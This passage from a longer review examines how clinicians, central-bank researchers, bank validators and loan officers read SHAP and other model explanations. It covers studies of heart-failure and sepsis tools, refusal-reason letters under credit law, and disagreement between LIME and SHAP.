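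The chart also doesn't show what the developers counted as decompensation. Haas and colleagues identified cases from entries in the medical record and confirmed them by checking that the patient had received furosemide, a drug that removes excess fluid. The model therefore learned from cases that doctors had already recognised and treated. Patients whose decompensation went unnoticed would count as healthy examples, and their charts would look reassuring.

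Clinicians notice some of these gaps themselves. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) gave ten doctors from a hospital in Pavia the records of past COVID-19 patients, with predictions of whether each patient needed a hospital bed or could go home. Five of the doctors specialised in infectious diseases and five in emergency medicine. Two doctors, one from each specialty, thought aloud as they worked, and the infectious-disease specialist saw the lack of face-to-face contact with the patients as a limitation.

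Clinicians have more information to add when a model uses few inputs. *A Clinical Decision Support System for the Prediction of Quality of Life in ALS* (Antoniadi, Galvin and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that estimates whether someone with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement, has a low quality of life. It uses only the patient's age at onset, how well the patient can breathe lying down, and whether the main caregiver had a job before taking on that role. One clinician who tried it called the areas assessed "very narrow".

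A SHAP chart for this tool might show that the caregiver's former employment raised the predicted risk more than any other feature. Clinicians can't change that history, but the chart could prompt a nurse to ask how the household is managing, and the answer would be more useful than the attribution itself.

### Acting on the alert or discounting it

After these checks, the cardiologist in the invented case has good reason to examine the patient. Her haemoglobin has fallen and her creatinine has risen, and both changes would deserve attention even without the model's alert. If both levels had been stable and the patient had felt well, the cardiologist might reasonably have attributed the alert to the patient's long-standing NT-proBNP level and waited for the next result.

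Nobody has observed cardiologists making this decision with the prototype. Twelve of the 15 participants in the heart-failure study spoke positively about the SHAP chart as a guide to action, but they were imagining how they would use it. One said they would consider it when choosing medication doses and look into problems such as anaemia or iron deficiency. Investigating anaemia is a sound response to low haemoglobin, but choosing a dose from a bar's length would be unsafe, because the bar shows how much a feature contributed to the prediction, not what a drug would do.

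The participants discussed this risk mainly with counterfactual explanations, which the study showed as three rows of altered blood values, each with the patient's resulting risk. In one row, raising haemoglobin lowered the risk, and a cardiologist warned that this might prompt someone to give a transfusion, which would be the wrong step. The internist pointed out that doctors can't influence NT-proBNP directly. A SHAP chart with a large bar for haemoglobin could lead to the same mistake, although it doesn't show a target value.

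Some participants may also have expected the chart to show whether they could rely on the prediction. When interviewers asked what information it gave about reliability or accuracy, nine responded positively and five negatively. A SHAP chart contains no such information, so a doctor who wants to know how often the model is wrong when it predicts 78% needs test results from similar patients.

Bergomi and colleagues' results suggest that clinicians don't discount predictions often enough. Each of the ten doctors judged ten cases, including five that the researchers had chosen because the model got them wrong. The doctors knew that some predictions were wrong, but not which ones. They agreed with the prediction in 86% of cases on average. Only 50 of the 100 judgements involved correct predictions, so the doctors accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones.

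The study doesn't show that the SHAP charts caused this. The doctors gave their verdicts after seeing three kinds of explanation, and none judged the cases without an explanation, so the study can't separate the explanations' effect from the prediction's. The five correct predictions always came first, which may have built trust. A prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what the hospital had done during the pandemic, and some of these cases were probably borderline patients whom a reasonable doctor could have admitted or sent home.

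In the think-aloud sessions, the emergency physician spent longer on the patients' data when the prediction was wrong, as if something didn't fit, yet both doctors in these sessions agreed with 90% of the predictions. Across the whole group, agreement tended to rise with years of experience. The three doctors who said they were familiar with AI agreed less often, in 70–80% of cases, but three people are too few to show that familiarity made the difference.

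### Why clinicians prefer SHAP charts

Twelve of the 15 participants in the heart-failure study ranked SHAP first. Two preferred Anchors, which produces a short rule under which the prediction will almost always stay the same, and one preferred counterfactual explanations. Ten ranked Anchors last. Participants liked SHAP's bars and colours, and eight said they gave a good overview.

The ranking reflects the particular displays as much as the methods. The SHAP chart covered a broad range of the model's blood values, while the Anchors rule included only two. The rule also applied to any risk between 67% and 100%, and a cardiologist objected that such a wide band didn't help decide which patient to see first. The internist said of the rule, "I already knew that." Participants also saw only one example of each method.

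People can prefer a chart without fully understanding it. Seven participants showed some confusion about SHAP, and one said, "I don't know what a SHAP value is." Six initially misread the counterfactual rows as measurements taken over time, and four were confused by the Anchors rule, for example about where its thresholds came from. The interviewers briefly explained how to read each format before asking about it. Haas and colleagues report that a short explanation cleared up the confusion about SHAP's labels and units, but a doctor reading the chart alone wouldn't have an interviewer to ask.

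In Pavia, the doctors watched a training video and then compared SHAP with two alternatives, AraucanaXAI and a Bayesian network. AraucanaXAI generates artificial patients similar to the real one and builds a small decision tree that a doctor can follow as a series of if-then steps. A Bayesian network is a separate prediction model, represented as a diagram of variables linked by probabilities. The doctors chose SHAP as the most suitable explanation in 58 of 100 judgements.

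Infectious-disease specialists chose SHAP 72% of the time, while emergency physicians chose it 44% of the time and AraucanaXAI 36%. The emergency physician who thought aloud liked AraucanaXAI because it resembled the mental flowcharts that emergency doctors use. Even doctors who rated the same cases often disagreed about how understandable or useful an explanation was.

SHAP was also the quickest to read. Both doctors who thought aloud averaged 17 seconds on each SHAP chart and more than 30 on each AraucanaXAI tree. In 17 seconds, a doctor can find the longest bars but can hardly compare the recorded values for more than 20 features. Bergomi and colleagues suggest that the extra effort of reading AraucanaXAI trees may encourage critical thinking, though their study didn't test whether it led to better decisions.

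Clinicians don't find every SHAP chart easy. Antoniadi and colleagues first used a *force plot*, which lines up the features' contributions as coloured segments that raise or lower the prediction. They invited all 28 members of a Dublin clinic's team to review it, and eight responded. Five agreed that it helped them understand the predictions, but only three said it added to their trust and only two that it helped them decide what to do. Most of the others were neutral. The developers replaced the force plot with a bar chart and a written account of each feature's effect, as one respondent had suggested, but did not test the new version in the same study.

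Eight of the heart-failure professionals wanted a combination of explanations. One proposed showing SHAP by default and the counterfactual explanation on a click. Nearly half of Brown and colleagues' participants also preferred several types together. For a routine alert, a single chart with values, ranges and trends would probably help more than three explanations that lack them.

### Negotiating over a treatment

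Some systems recommend a treatment instead of only giving the doctor a risk score. Sivaraman and colleagues studied such recommendations with 24 intensive-care clinicians: fifteen senior physicians, three trainee specialists and six advanced practice providers, who are not doctors but make treatment decisions. Each chose treatments for four past patients on a screen while thinking aloud. The patients had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors often disagree about how much intravenous fluid to give and when to use vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

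The system was a replica of the AI Clinician, a model that sorts patients into 750 groups by their vital signs and test results and picks one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses for each group. Participants treated one patient without AI, one with a written recommendation, one with a SHAP chart added, and one with a chart of five alternative treatments.

The SHAP chart showed the five features that contributed most to placing the patient in her group, and how far each was from the average. It didn't show why the model recommended a certain dose for that group, so a clinician could agree with every bar and still have no reason to accept the treatment.

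Participants rated the AI 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale with the SHAP chart than with text alone, and said it increased their confidence more. But the explanations didn't appear to change how often they followed the recommendation. Everyone saw the written recommendation before the SHAP chart, so part of the increase in ratings may have come from participants growing used to the system.

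The clinicians showed four patterns as they thought aloud. Some ignored the AI in every decision, and some accepted at least part of its advice every time. Others accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole. The rest negotiated, weighing the parts of a recommendation separately and following, adjusting or postponing each one.

One case shows why negotiation makes sense. For a 39-year-old woman with diabetes and poor kidney function, the AI recommended more fluid and more vasopressor. Most of the senior physicians who treated her without AI increased only the fluid. A clinician who saw the recommendation could therefore accept the fluid, hold back the vasopressor and recheck her blood pressure later.

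Following only half of a recommendation carries a risk that a SHAP chart doesn't show. The model scores combinations of doses, and the resulting combination may have a lower score than the recommended one. The chart of alternative treatments is more useful here because it shows the scores of five options and how often clinicians had chosen each one for similar patients. Even these scores are uncertain, because they come from past records and nobody had tested the AI Clinician's recommendations prospectively on patients. The researchers also chose cases in which the model disagreed with common practice, so clinicians may negotiate less when the advice is more conventional.

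### Who was reading the charts

Most of these studies recruited people who treat patients, but none observed them using attributions during actual care.

| Study | Readers | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Haas and colleagues | 15 heart-failure professionals | Judged three explanations of one past case |
| Bergomi and colleagues | 10 hospital doctors | Rated explanations and predictions for past patients |
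| Sivaraman and colleagues | 24 intensive-care clinicians | Chose treatments for past patients |
| Brown and colleagues | 39 nurses and physicians | Ranked warning signs in synthetic patients |
| Antoniadi and colleagues | 8 staff of an ALS clinic | Reviewed a prototype |
| Algeffari and colleagues | 5 clinicians | Rated charts from a research model |

The clinicians in Algeffari and colleagues' study most resembled the doctors in the 2022 interviews, because they were assessing a research model and had no decision to make about a patient. Only Sivaraman and colleagues asked participants to choose treatments, and those choices had no consequences.

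Regulation is part of the reason. Haas and colleagues explain that European developers generally need to certify an AI system as a medical device before they can test it in live care, but they must show that the system is transparent before they can get the certificate. Cost and time also discourage researchers from involving clinicians. Haas and colleagues cite a review of 213 studies of AI in cardiology in which almost half didn't evaluate their explanations and only 11% relied on feedback from health professionals.

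A hospital in Taiwan has recorded how often staff view SHAP explanations in a working system, but the system schedules nurses' shifts and isn't used for decisions about patients' treatment. *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* (Shia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes its first six months of use, from July to December 2023. All 156 nurses had an hour of training that covered how to read SHAP, and 82 of them (53%) viewed the explanations at least once per scheduling cycle.

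In a survey, 122 nurses said that SHAP explanations helped them understand their shifts, though only 82 viewed the explanations regularly. Some may have looked occasionally or heard the reasons from a manager. Nurses who viewed the explanations more often were also more satisfied, but satisfied nurses may have been more willing to look. One manager said they could show the explanation to anyone who questioned an assignment, and that complaints about unfair schedules had fallen.

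Shia and colleagues didn't test whether the nurses interpreted the charts correctly. The nurses could easily have misread them, because SHAP explained only the model that predicts how much work each nurse can take on, not the separate program that then built the schedule from staffing rules, legal limits and everyone's preferences. A nurse who wanted to know why she had to work on Saturday night could learn from the chart that her recent overtime had lowered her predicted capacity, but not that two colleagues had asked for the same night off.

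## How are attributions read in lending and other financial decisions?

In lending, several people may read attributions from the same model for different purposes. A policy researcher studies how the model treats thousands of borrowers, a validator at the bank who works separately from the model's developers checks whether it is fit to use, and a loan officer decides a single application. Most of these readers never meet the applicant, whereas a doctor who doubts an attribution can examine the patient. An applicant who is refused gets a letter listing a few reasons, without a chart of the attributions.

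These readers need different things from the same numbers:

| Reader | Top features | Sign | Comparison between features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy researcher | Which features matter, and for which borrowers | How the contribution changes over the feature's whole range | Whether the order holds across groups, years and models |
| Model validator | Whether the leading features belong in a credit decision | Whether the direction makes sense | Whether several similar features add up to one large influence |
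| Loan officer | Which entries in the file to check first | Which entries count against this applicant | Seldom needed beyond the first few |
| Refused applicant | Only the features that counted against her | Whether her value was too high or too low | Decides which four or five reasons reach her letter |

### How central-bank researchers work through a model

The 2022 interviews with twelve policy researchers recorded only general habits. Two Bank of England working papers, which give their authors' views and not the Bank's, describe the steps in examining a particular model.

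*Machine learning explainability in finance* (Bracke, Datta and colleagues, 2019) examines a model that predicts which mortgages will default. Its method, Quantitative Input Influence, estimates Shapley values by changing the inputs and rerunning the model, much as SHAP does. The main drivers of predicted default included the loan-to-value ratio (the size of the mortgage relative to the property's value) and the current interest rate. The researchers compared these drivers with earlier research in economics and finance and found that the two agreed.

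They then found that explanations varied widely between groups of loans, so they clustered the explanations. This partly addresses the complaint of the 21 interviewees who wanted more on subgroups. In a hypothetical portfolio, the loan-to-value ratio might add six percentage points to the predicted risk of recent buyers with small deposits and almost nothing to that of older borrowers who have just moved to a higher interest rate. A researcher asking why the model predicts that the older borrowers will default needs their group's explanation, because an average over the whole portfolio would mix the two groups.

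Bracke and colleagues ran simulations on data that the model had not seen in training or testing, and concluded that notable uncertainties about the model remained. Agreement with earlier research did not remove them, just as a cardiologist's agreement with a chart doesn't show that the prediction is right.

Explanations can also change over time. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) examines models that predict financial distress in Italian firms between 2009 and 2019. When financial conditions worsened, firms' liquidity and debt became more important to the predictions. A ranking of features from a calm year could therefore mislead a policy researcher who uses it during a crisis.

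Buckmann and Joseph (2022) describe their steps more fully in *An interpretable machine learning workflow with an application to economic forecasting*. Their models forecast the change in US unemployment a year ahead, so the paper is evidence about policy research in general, not loan models. They chose ten monthly series as features, including past unemployment, industrial production and the S&P 500.

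The researchers first checked that a complicated model was worth explaining, since they could have kept a simpler one if it predicted just as well. For 1990–2019, gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, missed the actual change by 0.56 percentage points on average. The average error was 0.64 points for a linear model with the same features and 0.61 for a simple model that used only past unemployment.

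In the second step, Buckmann and Joseph calculated Shapley values for each month and ranked the features by their share of the total absolute contribution. Industrial production, the S&P 500, consumption and past unemployment ranked highest. For the five leading features, they also plotted each month's contribution against the feature's value. The plots showed, for example, that large falls in the stock market raised the unemployment forecast a lot, while large rises lowered it only a little. The four machine-learning methods learned similar curves, which made Buckmann and Joseph more confident that the curves were meaningful.

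In one curve, a moderate rise in past unemployment raised the forecast, but oddly, a very large rise raised it less or even lowered it. Buckmann and Joseph marked the recession months on the plot and found that these made up much of the falling part of the curve. Adding a recession indicator to the model made the pattern easier to interpret but reduced the average error only from 0.559 to 0.554. The model had apparently already learned to treat recessions differently without the indicator.

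The third step tests the contributions against what actually happened:

$$y_t=\phi_0+\sum_k \beta_k\,\phi_k(x_t)+\varepsilon_t$$

Here *y* is the actual change in unemployment for month *t*, φ*ₖ* is feature *k*'s Shapley value and ε is the error. A β of 1 means that the feature's contributions match the outcome in size. A β above 1 means that the model gives the feature too little weight, and a β that isn't reliably above zero means that the contributions may be noise. The results for gradient boosting include the following:

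| Feature | Share of total contribution, with sign | β | Reliably above zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | −0.217 | 1.13 | Yes |
| S&P 500 | −0.191 | 0.94 | Yes |
| Consumption | −0.177 | 1.10 | Yes |
| Past unemployment | +0.175 | 1.44 | Yes |
| Business loans | −0.066 | 3.09 | Yes |
| Personal income | +0.040 | −0.39 | No |

Unlike a SHAP chart, the test lets policy researchers check each feature's contributions against actual outcomes as well as against the model. Personal income moved the forecasts, but there is no good evidence that it moved them in the right direction.

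The signs in the table need careful reading because Buckmann and Joseph take them from a regression of the outcome on the features, not from the Shapley values. The plus beside past unemployment therefore describes a straight line, although the model's own curve rises and then falls. They warn that the figures are not marginal effects unless the model is linear. They recommend this kind of table for decision makers who know regression tables, but those readers are the most likely to mistake the figures for marginal effects.

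Buckmann and Joseph label nearly every table and chart with the audience they suggest for it. Analysts get the comparisons between models, while decision makers get the ranking from the best model and that model's curves if they are robust. The researchers note that no single scheme suits every institution.

Reading only the top 5 to 8 features works tolerably well when a model has ten. When Buckmann and Joseph used all 97 series, the top ten accounted for only 32–41% of the total attribution in the three best models, and it took 39 to 53 features to reach 80%. The models' curves also no longer agreed well. The best forecasts with 97 features were slightly more accurate than the best with ten, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Compressing the 97 series into two combined features gave a lower error of 0.52, but each combination mixed so many series that it had no simple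 economic meaning. Buckmann and Joseph conclude that a small set of features chosen by experts offers the best balance between accuracy and interpretability.

*Should we trust the credit decisions provided by machine learning models* measures how well explanations of credit models match a known underlying truth, which none of the studies above could do. SHAP was better at capturing the relevant features, but the explanations varied considerably with the dataset and the model. A policy researcher therefore can't assume that a method that is accurate on one lender's data will be accurate on another's.

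### What a bank's validator checks

FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026) describes how large US banks manage these models. FinRegLab, a non-profit research centre, wrote it with a working group of banks. It is a good guide to what banks consider sound practice, but it doesn't measure how often they follow it.

A validator has to judge whether the model relies on sensible relationships and will stay reliable when conditions change. FinRegLab (2023) reports a common worry that, without knowing this, lenders would find it harder to diagnose unfairness or poor performance. A SHAP ranking shows which features to examine, but the validator also needs to know how the model's output changes as each feature increases. FinRegLab describes banks using SHAP together with partial dependence plots for this reason.

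Suppose such a plot shows high predicted risk for people with very little credit or a lot of it, and lower risk for people with a moderate amount. This makes sense, since someone with little credit has a short record and someone with a lot may be overstretched. The bank could make the model's explanations simpler by requiring predicted risk to always rise or always fall as credit increases. But FinRegLab warns that this could make the predictions worse by missing the risk in one of the two groups.

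Validators also have to decide whether the explanation method is good enough. Early on, some companies built a second, linear model to imitate the machine-learning model and explained the imitation instead. FinRegLab says lenders should not use this approach to produce the reasons they give refused applicants, because it can't accurately measure how much each feature matters in the original model. This objection doesn't rule out LIME, because LIME fits a new linear model for each case, but a validator should want to see the measure of fit for every refusal it explains. According to FinRegLab, lenders have increasingly moved to Shapley-based methods, often Tree SHAP. In FinRegLab's earlier research with Stanford economists, many of the SHAP-based tools performed well and other tools did not.

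After launching a model, some banks track the reasons they give for refusals. If the share of refusals citing "recent missed payments" rose from 30% to 45% within a few months, the applicants or the model's behavior might have changed. The attributions would not show which, but the rise would give the bank a reason to investigate.

The people who approve a model often can't interpret its explanations. For *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025) interviewed 20 finance professionals between April and November 2025, mostly from European institutions. They included developers, managers, analysts and executives at banks, software vendors and consultancies, but nobody listed as a loan officer.

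One interviewee had built a credit-card model that used signals such as app logins and cash-machine use. The business team didn't understand the model's SHAP plots because they "were so used to the regression coefficients", so he went through the plots by hand and sorted the features by whether their relationship with the prediction was linear, inverse or complex. This showed the team what happens to the prediction as a feature increases, which they could have read from a coefficient but not from the sign on one customer's chart.

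The translation probably mattered most for surprising features. For instance, having a personal loan but no credit card counted against a customer in this model. The bank used the model and expanded its credit-card base by 40%, but that doesn't show that the business team understood the explanations.

Another interviewee's company used language models to turn Shapley values into readable text, and a third interviewee insisted on constantly checking such output by hand. Evite and colleagues warn that the text may be plausible but unfaithful to the model. A reviewer can catch some errors by comparing the features, signs and order in the text with those in the original list. An invented reason for a correct number, such as "your frequent cash withdrawals suggest financial stress", is harder to catch because the list contains nothing to compare it with.

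Most interviewees treated accuracy and compliance as prerequisites for discussing a system's explanations. After that, whether staff would use the system depended on whether they could understand it. Two project managers at one bank said the European Central Bank and the European Banking Authority don't allow black-box models for decisions, while an interviewee in Asia said regulators there seldom asked how a model worked. These are individual accounts of the rules, but they suggest why two banks with the same software may put very different amounts of effort into explaining its output.

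### What a loan officer can do with a chart

In an example from FinRegLab, a lender automatically approves applicants with a credit score of 700 or more and refuses those below 600. Applicants who score in between may get further analysis. A loan officer at such a lender would mostly see borderline cases, where a single wrong entry can change the outcome.

The officer could use the attributions in the invented loan chart as a list of things to verify. The applicant's debt-to-income ratio lowered the predicted probability of approval by 0.12. If the applicant has since paid off a car loan that is still in the file, the officer can correct the entry and run the model again. The officer should also check salary, even though its contribution was positive, because an overstated salary would make the prediction too favourable.

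Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025), in *Crediting Humans*, examined what determines whether people have any real influence on automated consumer lending. They used documents, round tables and expert interviews to map the lending process and the people in it. They started from the premise that rules often require a human in the process but don't address whether that person has the means to change the result. Workload, stress and fatigue affect judgement, and people who work with an automated system for a long time may lose the skills they need to oversee it.

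Züger and colleagues propose that one role of the human is to handle special cases. Suppose an applicant has just returned from ten years abroad and has almost no local credit history. A SHAP chart would show a large negative contribution for the short history, which accurately describes the model. A loan officer can see that the history is short because the applicant was abroad, ask for foreign bank records and decide without relying on the score. The chart helps here only if the officer has the time to ask and the authority to overrule the model.

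An officer who can do neither is just approving whatever the system recommends. Züger and colleagues find this especially troubling when the company has put the officer there to take the blame for the system's decisions. It can also matter legally, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and companies have sometimes added a person to avoid the restriction. In the Schufa case (C-634/21), which concerned a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Züger and colleagues conclude that a process in which someone merely accepts the system's recommendation is still automated.

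Adding a SHAP chart to the officer's screen wouldn't change that conclusion. To show real oversight, a bank would need records of officers correcting entries, requesting documents and departing from the recommendation. Experiments have tested how well people decide when they are shown attributions, and the ones closest to lending involve fraud analysts.

### How contributions become reasons for a refusal

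The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to tell refused applicants the "principal reasons" for the decision. The reasons must be specific and describe factors the lender used, and no principal reason can be left out. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor mattered. Regulators discourage listing more than four or five reasons, because a long list overloads applicants. If the lender relied on a credit score, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to disclose the key factors that lowered the score.

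A lender that uses SHAP can turn contributions into reasons in five steps:

1. It chooses a group of people to compare the applicant with and uses them as the background data.
2. It calculates each feature's contribution to the difference between the applicant and that group.
3. It adds up the contributions of features that belong to the same reason.
4. It discards the reasons that helped the applicant and ranks the rest.
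5. It prints the top four or five in everyday language.

The fourth step changes which features count as "top". In the invented loan chart, salary (+0.09) was among the top three, but it can't be a reason for refusal, so employment length (−0.04) replaces it.

In FinRegLab's example of the third step, the applicant has missed card payments, gone over her credit limit and been bankrupt. Positive attributions here count towards refusal.

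| Feature | Shapley value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments on bank cards, last 30 days | 0.20 | Recent missed card payments |
| Missed payments on store cards, last 30 days | 0.20 | Recent missed card payments |
| Missed payments on bank cards, last 90 days | 0.15 | Recent missed card payments |
| Missed payments on store cards, last 90 days | 0.15 | Recent missed card payments |
| Share of credit limit in use today | 0.10 | Credit use too high |
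| Average share in use, last six months | 0.10 | Credit use too high |
| Total unsecured debt | 0.10 | Unsecured balances too high |
| Bankruptcies, last five years | 0.10 | Recent bankruptcy |

Without grouping, the four reasons in the letter would all concern missed card payments. With grouping, missed payments get 0.70, credit use 0.20, and unsecured balances and bankruptcy 0.10 each, so the applicant learns about all four problems.

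FinRegLab considers it valid to add the Shapley values within a group because they keep their meaning when summed. That is true of the total, but Jullum and colleagues showed that a group's sum can differ from the value SHAP would give the group as a single feature. The difference is unlikely to matter for missed payments, which lead by a wide margin. It could change the order of nearly tied reasons, and so determine which one gets the last place in the letter.

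Groups can also be too broad. "Problems with your credit record" would cover six or more of these features, but it wouldn't help the applicant find a mistake. FinRegLab notes that a very narrow reason, such as "90-day delinquencies on mortgage loans", may lead someone to pay the mortgage first and neglect other debts, although missing those payments would do similar harm. Some lenders therefore write "recent delinquencies on credit accounts", which is less useful to someone whose file wrongly lists a missed mortgage payment.

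The wording of a reason can also give the wrong direction. A model may treat both very low and very high credit use as risky. If the software always prints "credit use too high" when that feature counts against someone, a person who hardly uses credit will get a false reason and may respond by using even less. The feature's contribution has the same sign in both cases, so to choose the right words the lender needs to know the applicant's credit use and how the model's predicted risk changes with it. The law doesn't require lenders to state a direction, but any direction they state must be correct.

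Some reasons for refusing a loan never appear in the attributions. Suppose a lender refuses everyone who has been bankrupt in the past two years, whatever the model predicts. The letter to the applicant must cite the bankruptcy, but SHAP explains only the model and may rank the bankruptcy tenth or leave it out. In the invented loan chart, the largest bar is the credit score, which is itself the output of another model. FinRegLab says a lender can't just tell an applicant that her score was insufficient. The lender has to find out what lowered the score, and the SHAP chart for its own model doesn't show this.

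The reasons given for refusing an applicant can change with the comparison group, even when everything else stays the same. Official guidance describes comparing the applicant with those at or just above the minimum passing score or with the average of all applicants, and it allows similar methods. Many lenders that use SHAP compare refused applicants with approved ones, and some lenders use the highest achievable score.

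In an invented example, a linear model adds 0.002 to an applicant's score for each thousand of salary and 0.01 for each year of credit history, and subtracts 0.05 for each missed payment. One applicant earns 50 thousand and has four years of credit history and one missed payment.

| Comparison group (average salary, years, missed payments) | Salary | Credit history | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
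| All applicants (40, 9, 0.8) | +0.02 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Just above the cut-off (45, 6, 0.2) | +0.01 | −0.02 | −0.04 |
| Approved applicants (65, 12, 0.1) | −0.03 | −0.08 | −0.045 |
| Highest possible score (120, 30, 0) | −0.14 | −0.26 | −0.05 |

The applicant's main problem is the missed payment if the lender compares her with people who only just passed, and her short credit history under the other three comparisons. Her salary counts in her favour in two rows but is the second most important reason for refusal in the last. Comparing her with the highest possible score gives more weight to features with a wide range, because almost everyone is far from the best value on them, but the lender doesn't need to change this comparison when it moves the cut-off. The people just above the cut-off are the closest comparison for an applicant who wants to know why others got a loan and she didn't.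 But few applicants may fall in that group, and a small background sample makes the ranking less stable. The top three features for Hwang and colleagues' refused applicant changed completely with a new background sample, so the refusal letter could have given different reasons depending on the sample used.

FinRegLab describes a test for the whole procedure. The lender picks one of the reasons in a refused applicant's letter and replaces all the values behind it with those of a randomly chosen applicant from among the best. It then runs the model again. The score should improve and the reason should fall in the ranking. The lender repeats the test with several good applicants and averages the results. For the applicant in FinRegLab's table, the test would replace all four counts of missed payments at once, so it wouldn't create someone with three missed payments in 90 days but none in any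 related column.

This is stronger evidence than the attribution alone because it shows how the model responds, but it tests a very large change. A reason can pass this test when the applicant is given an almost perfect payment record and still be poor advice for someone who could realistically avoid only one more missed payment. The test also leaves features outside the group unchanged. If total debt belongs to one reason and the debt-to-income ratio to another, the altered applicant can have little debt and a high debt-to-income ratio, a combination no real person would have.

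### What refused applicants can demand

The US duty to give specific reasons comes from the statute and its implementing regulation, so it doesn't depend on any one piece of guidance. In April 2026, FinRegLab still cited guidance that lenders should not pick the closest reason from the regulation's sample list if they didn't use that factor. By then, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes the regulation, had proposed that it state that the statute doesn't cover disparate impact, meaning neutral criteria that put a protected group at a disadvantage without good reason. The proposal concerns discrimination claims, not refusal letters, but it would give less legal weight under federal law to a chart that shows heavy reliance on a neutral feature that disadvantages one group. Some state laws would still cover disparate impact.

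Under EU law, people's rights depend on the decision being automated, not on it being a refusal. They can contest an automated decision, give their view and ask for a human to intervene. In a second credit-scoring case, Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), the Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that they can also demand an intelligible explanation of how the company actually used their data. The court said a complex formula isn't enough, but suggested that telling the person how much different data would have changed the result could be. The EU's AI Act will add duties for high-risk systems, but the EU has postponed these until December 2027 at the earliest.

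The court suggested a counterfactual explanation, which a lender can't read off a SHAP chart. To tell an applicant whether she would have passed without her missed payment, the lender has to remove the missed payment from the input, run the model again and compare the new score with the cut-off.

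## What do readers do when two explanations disagree?

A lender that runs both LIME and SHAP on a refused application may get two charts with different top features, or the same features with opposite signs. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) examines how often such conflicts arise and what people do about them. Its participants were data scientists, engineers and academic researchers, so the results are only indirect evidence about doctors and policy researchers.

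### What data scientists count as disagreement

Krishna and colleagues first interviewed 25 data scientists at three US technology and financial services companies for 30 minutes each. Twenty-two said they almost always use several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The researchers recruited through the companies' explainability groups and mailing lists, so data scientists in general probably compare methods less often.

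The interviewees described four kinds of disagreement:

| What differs between the explanations | Interviewees who look at it (of 25) |
|---|---|
| The set of top features | 21 (84%) |
| The signs of the top features | 19 (76%) |
| The order of the top features | 18 (72%) |
| The relative order of chosen features, such as salary and credit score | 16 (64%) |

Readers typically look at the top 5 to 10 features, much as doctors and policy researchers look at the top 5 to 8. Nearly all of these readers (24) said the sizes of contributions aren't comparable between methods, so they don't treat a difference in size as a disagreement.

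One interviewee saw bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another, and concluded that they could trust the prediction with the first explanation but not with the second. But both explanations describe the same prediction, so its reliability doesn't depend on which one the reader sees. The conflict is a reason to check the explanations, but it doesn't show whether the applicant would have repaid the loan.

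### Six measures of agreement

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Four of them compare the top *k* features of two explanations. If *T*ₐ and *T*ᵦ are the two sets of top features, then

$$\text{feature agreement}=\frac{|T_a\cap T_b|}{k}$$

Rank agreement counts only the shared features that have the same place in both lists, sign agreement counts only those with the same sign, and signed rank agreement counts only those that match in both place and sign. All three also divide the count by *k*, so a score of 1 means full agreement.

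The other two measures use any set of features the reader cares about. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of pairs that both explanations put in the same order. Rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient, which for *n* features without ties is

$$r_s=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where *d* is the difference between a feature's two places. It runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for opposite ones.

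Suppose LIME and SHAP give these top three features for a refused applicant:

| Place | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Credit score (−) | Credit score (−) |
| 2 | Salary (+) | Debt-to-income ratio (−) |
| 3 | Debt-to-income ratio (−) | Salary (−) |

The six measures give very different impressions of this one case:

| Measure | What matches | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | All three features | 1 |
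| Sign agreement | Credit score, debt-to-income ratio | 2/3 |
| Rank agreement | Credit score | 1/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Credit score | 1/3 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Two of the three pairs | 2/3 |
| Rank correlation | Two features differ by one place each | 0.5 |

For a refusal letter, the sign matters most, because salary would be one of the reasons under SHAP but not under LIME. The order of the second and third features makes no difference if the letter lists both, but it would matter to a policy researcher asking whether the model gives more weight to debt than to salary. Feature agreement is perfect here, so neither reader would learn of the disagreement from that measure.

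Rank agreement can also exaggerate a conflict. If one method ranks four features A, B, C, D and the other ranks them D, A, B, C, no feature has the same rank in both lists, so rank agreement is zero, even though both methods put A, B and C in the same order. Krishna and colleagues also tried a version that gives partial credit for close ranks.

### How often the methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient-based methods. Two of their datasets were tables: COMPAS, with seven features for 4,937 defendants, and German Credit, with twenty features for 1,000 loan applicants. COMPAS is a commercial score that US judges use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The researchers trained a logistic regression, a neural network, a random forest and gradient-boosted trees on each dataset.

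For the neural network trained on COMPAS, ten of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for multiple defendants, meaning that the two methods' feature rankings were closer to opposite than to identical. Sampling noise wasn't the main cause. Seven features have only 128 combinations, so the researchers could calculate the SHAP values exactly, and they increased LIME's sample until its results settled.

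Feature agreement was somewhat higher than most of the other measures, but two random lists of features would score 0.71 on average. The researchers compared the top five of seven features, so any two lists had to share at least three. A reader who sees that two methods "agree on 70% of the top features" therefore needs to know how many features there were in total.

Disagreement was generally stronger on German Credit than on COMPAS. Krishna and colleagues suggest this may be because German Credit has twenty features, which can be ordered in many more ways than the seven in COMPAS. Disagreement was also about as strong or stronger for the neural network compared with logistic regression. They think a complicated model may be harder for every method to describe, so each describes it wrongly in a different way.

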